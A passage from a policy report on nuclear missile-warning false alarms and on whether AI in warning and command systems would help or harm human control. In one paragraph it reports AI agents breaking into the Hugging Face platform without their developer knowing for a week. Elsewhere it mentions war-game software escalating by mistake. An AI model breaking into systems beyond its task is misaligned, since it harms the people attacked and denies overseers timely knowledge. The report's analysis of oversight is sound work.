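Regional operators normally have to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before releasing a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one. This removes less protection than it may seem to, because a second press by the same person guards against a slip of the hand but adds no information about the missile. The way the instruction labels mistakes is more worrying, because it gives an operator in doubt a reason to send the report. Failing to report a real missile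 is a "mission failure", while a false report calls for a cancellation message.

Hayes worries that a regional war could now set off a global warning system within minutes. An uneventful shift at the main satellite base in Colorado may involve 6 to 20 missiles, while recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. That increase gives the system far more chances to make a mistake, but it also gives crews far more practice with launches that don't threaten the United States. The officers of 1979 were good at doubting alerts partly because they had dealt with so many. Nobody outside the system can tell which effect is larger, because no public count like the Senate's covers recent years.

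### China and the fused verdict

China has built the large radars and infrared satellites that dual phenomenology needs, but it is uncertain whether its rules require both to agree. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom of the University of California, Berkeley, judge that they probably don't, but say that nobody can assess this with high confidence. They rely on Chinese military writing and technical journals, which show researchers' interests but not what launch officers must do.

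Much of that writing puts speed first. One report praised the director of a missile-force research office for removing security measures that slowed down command. An analysis of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that the main concern was missing an attack. Chinese experts do know about false alarms. Writing in the military's newspaper, one cited the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. They mostly propose technical solutions, such as better filtering of infrared data.

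Richter and Tom are most concerned about data fusion, in which software combines readings from several sensors into a single assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infrared reading raises the odds of an attack 10,000-fold and that the radar detects nothing. If the radar would miss half of all real missiles at that stage, the lack of a detection only halves the odds. Together, the two readings still raise the odds 5,000-fold, which would pass a threshold of 1,000. A rule requiring both sensors to detect a missile would block the alert.

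Fusion gives the better answer if the figure of 10,000 is right, but a fault in the infrared system can make that figure far too high, and the fused verdict would not show the error. Requiring the sensors to agree limits how much harm any one of them can do. China could get both benefits if its software showed officers each sensor's verdict next to the fused one. Richter and Tom say that evidence of separate verdicts would make them more confident in China's safeguards.

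### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

American early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The dispute is over whether to give more capable systems a larger role in judging what the sensors detect.

Supporters expect AI to find patterns in satellite and radar data faster than people can, which would give leaders more time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks this could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Blair's timeline suggests a limit to the time saved. Satellites detect a launch after about one minute, and warning teams report their confidence at about four, so even an instant assessment would save at most about three minutes. It would not make the radar reading arrive any sooner.

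Messmer also sets out the main objection. Developers have very little data from nuclear crises to train a system on, so the system might misread a crisis, and officers may lack the time and information to challenge it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that nuclear-armed and other states share such concerns about reliability. They add that corrupted training data could skew a system's output, and that the system's opacity would hide the error.

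The shortage of data is more serious for recognising a mass attack than for recognising an ordinary false alarm. Warning centres have decades of recordings of sunlight, aurorae, space launches and missile tests. An AI system could learn from these to recognise ordinary false alarms, probably better than older software does. No recordings exist of a mass attack, so the system would have to learn to recognise one from simulations. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system trained on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one.

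An AI system can also find information in a sensor's data that people had overlooked, but it cannot add information the sensor never collected. It may therefore reduce routine false alarms without making the remaining alerts any easier to check. Those alerts would be the unusual ones, and the crews receiving them would have become used to the system being right.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends letting decision-makers check the AI's conclusions against independent sources, and using several algorithms trained on different data. This would protect against one bad data set but, as with the proposed American dead hand, not against a false signal that reached every algorithm. Higgins also wants warning systems to keep working without AI, which would give officers something to compare the AI's output with.

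Neither Messmer nor Higgins cites a measured false-alarm rate for an AI warning system, so the argument rests on reasoning about what such systems should do. A military could run an AI system alongside its existing one for several years, without acting on the AI system's alerts, and compare the two systems' mistakes. This would measure the AI system's false alarms well but would hardly test its ability to detect a real attack.

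### Telling the other side

A hotline lets one government tell another why it is acting, which sensors cannot detect. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, Soviet sensors might have detected US aircraft flying to the area, but they could not have shown the aircraft's purpose. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate.

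During a missile alert, a simple denial would be weak evidence because an attacker would send one too. If innocent governments denied an attack 99% of the time and attackers did so 90% of the time, a denial would lower the odds of an attack by only about 9%. A message helps more when the receiver can check it. If Moscow reported that one missile had left a certain base by accident and would land at a certain point in the ocean, American radar could confirm the path.

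Advance notice of a launch avoids the problem of having too little time to check an alert. Under a May 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before any test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. An attacker could send a false notice, but a notice about one missile would not explain the arrival of hundreds. The weak point is that the receiving government may not pass the notice on to the people monitoring for launches. In 1995, Norway's notice reached Moscow but not the radar crew.

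A joint warning centre would have let each side see launch data from the other's sensors. American and Russian officers tried this for a few weeks in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Later in 2000 the two presidents signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability. Russia had more to gain, because by late 2015 it had only one working warning satellite. But its officers would still have had to consider that an attacker might send them false data.

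New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had required the two countries to exchange data on their missiles and bombers, but most of the exchange stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The data helped each side learn what the other's forces normally looked like, and an analyst without that knowledge may mistake routine maintenance for preparation for an attack. However, the data could not have shown whether a particular alert was true.

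Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing the 1988 agreement, which doesn't depend on New START. The governments don't routinely publish their notices, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the exchange continues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

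### A channel for AI incidents

The newest channel is between the United States and China and covers AI. An earlier attempt failed in 2024, when American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents after their presidents met in September 2026. The US government calls the subject "super intelligence" rather than AI, the term the Chinese government uses.

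The channel was still being set up in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the work to establish it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also describes it as in development.

The channel's most useful message would be that an apparent attack was an accident. In Payne's war games, an opponent never learned when the program had escalated a move by mistake, which a government could report through this channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the policy analyst Paul Triolo, who expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

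A government can report only what it knows, which could make the channel slow. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A week would be far too long if an agent had got into a nuclear command network. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, thinks word should reach both leaders quickly in such a case.

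### Waiting for the explosion

Waiting about half an hour would show whether a missile attack was real, because the warheads would either explode or not. American satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Strategic Instruction 534-16 requires officers to assess each explosion. The objection to waiting is that by then the attack may have killed the president or destroyed the command system or the missiles.

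James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that a president who is unsure about a warning could order a strike that begins a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. He calls this option "decide under attack" and would keep immediate launch for a president who is certain.

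| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The United States retaliates | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order | The president may die before ordering retaliation | Nothing happens |
| Order a delayed strike | Retaliation follows even if the president dies | The president cancels the strike |

Winnefeld insists that his proposal differs from Russia's Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, because the president stays in control. That is true only while the president can reach the forces. If the cancellation never arrives, the strike goes ahead. Perimeter's designers rejected a version with a timer for much the same reason.

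He considers this risk minuscule because it would take a false warning, a launch order and the loss of the president or the command system at the same time. His estimate depends on those events being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm leads to a delayed order once in a thousand years, and that an unrelated fault blocks the cancellation once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of a mistaken strike would then be one in 10 million per year. If 1% of those false alarms came from a hacker who also had an even chance of blocking the cancellation, the yearly chance would rise to about one in 200,000.

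Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, accept that an attacker might fake a warning and then cut communications. They answer that if the warning were false, no warheads would have destroyed the alternative lines, so the president would have hours to find one that worked. Making the order lapse unless sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil would give stronger protection. The old instructions that gave generals advance authority to launch had a similar condition. Such a condition would do little to hinder the order in a real attack, because there would be many explosions to detect.

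### What an immediate launch adds

Montoya and Kemp go further than Winnefeld and would abolish launch under attack. They argue that the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether it launches before or after the warheads land, so being able to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false.

The argument works only if enough missiles survive an attack, so Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, running each of four scenarios 10,000 times. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When Russia fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, about 102 survived. The simulation assumed that no Russian weapon failed and that no explosion disrupted other incoming warheads, so more missiles would probably survive a real attack. Roughly a thousand warheads on submarines would also remain.

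They then compared the survivors with the targets, estimating that American planners would assign 300 of the 400 missiles to Russian silos and bases and 100 to everything else. After an all-out attack, the silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting, and the 102 survivors could cover the rest. The survivors are enough only if Russia fires everything. After a smaller attack, many Russian silos would still be full, and 205 American missiles could not cover all 400 assignments without help from the submarines.

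More importantly, the simulation counts missiles but leaves out the people who give the orders. Blair feared that a few dozen warheads could leave the country unable to order retaliation. If a real attack had a one in five chance of doing so, launching on warning would add retaliation in a fifth of real attacks, so the claim that it adds nothing would be wrong. Winnefeld's delayed order addresses this fear because the president gives it before the warheads land. His proposal works better if Montoya and Kemp are right that many missiles would survive, so the two together make a better case for waiting than either does alone.

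If the US delayed its launch during an attack, it would still lose half or more of its land-based missiles, and the simulation considered an attack by Russia alone, not by Russia and China together. But the US government's own position makes it hard to argue that this loss would be decisive. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of official policy, kept the option of launching under attack but said that the country did not rely on it and that its forces could withstand a first strike.

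### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the statements, and News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports India's latest one. Only some of the promises cover the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

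| State | What it has promised | Does this cover the warning behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022, jointly with the United States) | Yes |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
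| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) | Not explicitly |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (October 2026) | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use them | Not explicitly |

These states have not agreed on what the terms mean. In 2024 Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear-armed states are holding no active talks on how to carry out or enforce the principle.

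Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 also states a policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". This policy is narrower than the promise the administration made in 2026. It covers carrying out the president's decision, but not the warning that prompts it.

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes that, of the nine nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan abstained and the other six voted against.

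The three Western powers opposed a text close to their own promise. They may have objected to its wider scope, since it covers whole systems and not just the actions critical to a decision. They may also have disliked its opening, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The vote shows that these governments would not accept this wording as a common rule, but it is poor evidence that they want machines to make launch decisions.

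At a meeting in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### A person who sees only the machine's picture

Critics object that a promise of human control means little if the person sees only what the machine shows. Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary sergeant at the Colorado satellite base in 2028. He used to check each alert against the raw sensor data, but new software prevents him from accessing it, and he has under two minutes to report.

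The objection is correct about information. If the sergeant rejected nine out of ten alerts at random, he would pass on a tenth of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones, so an alert he passed on would be no more likely to be real than before.

His refusals could still do some good. If a false launch would be far worse than a late response to a real attack, a country gains from acting on fewer alerts, even if some of those it ignores are real. The operator who shot down Flight 752 would also have done better to hold fire as ordered. But that benefit comes from a rule about what to do without confirmation, and a machine could follow the same rule, perhaps more reliably.

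A person adds more by bringing in facts the machine was not given. In 1960, people doubted an attack warning because Khrushchev was in New York, but no one can count on having such a fact. American officers had a more dependable check in 1979, because direct lines from the sensors bypassed the faulty display.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a minimum standard under which decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This improves on the promises in the table, but an officer could meet every part of the standard and still have nothing to base a challenge on. The standard would also need to require at least one sensor reading that the AI system has not processed.

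Foreign inspectors could hardly verify any of this without seeing how the warning system works, which is among the secrets governments guard most closely. A government can test its own system more easily. It could run an exercise in which its officers receive a realistic false alert, like the one NORAD's officers received by accident in 1979, and time how long they take to find a reading that contradicts it.
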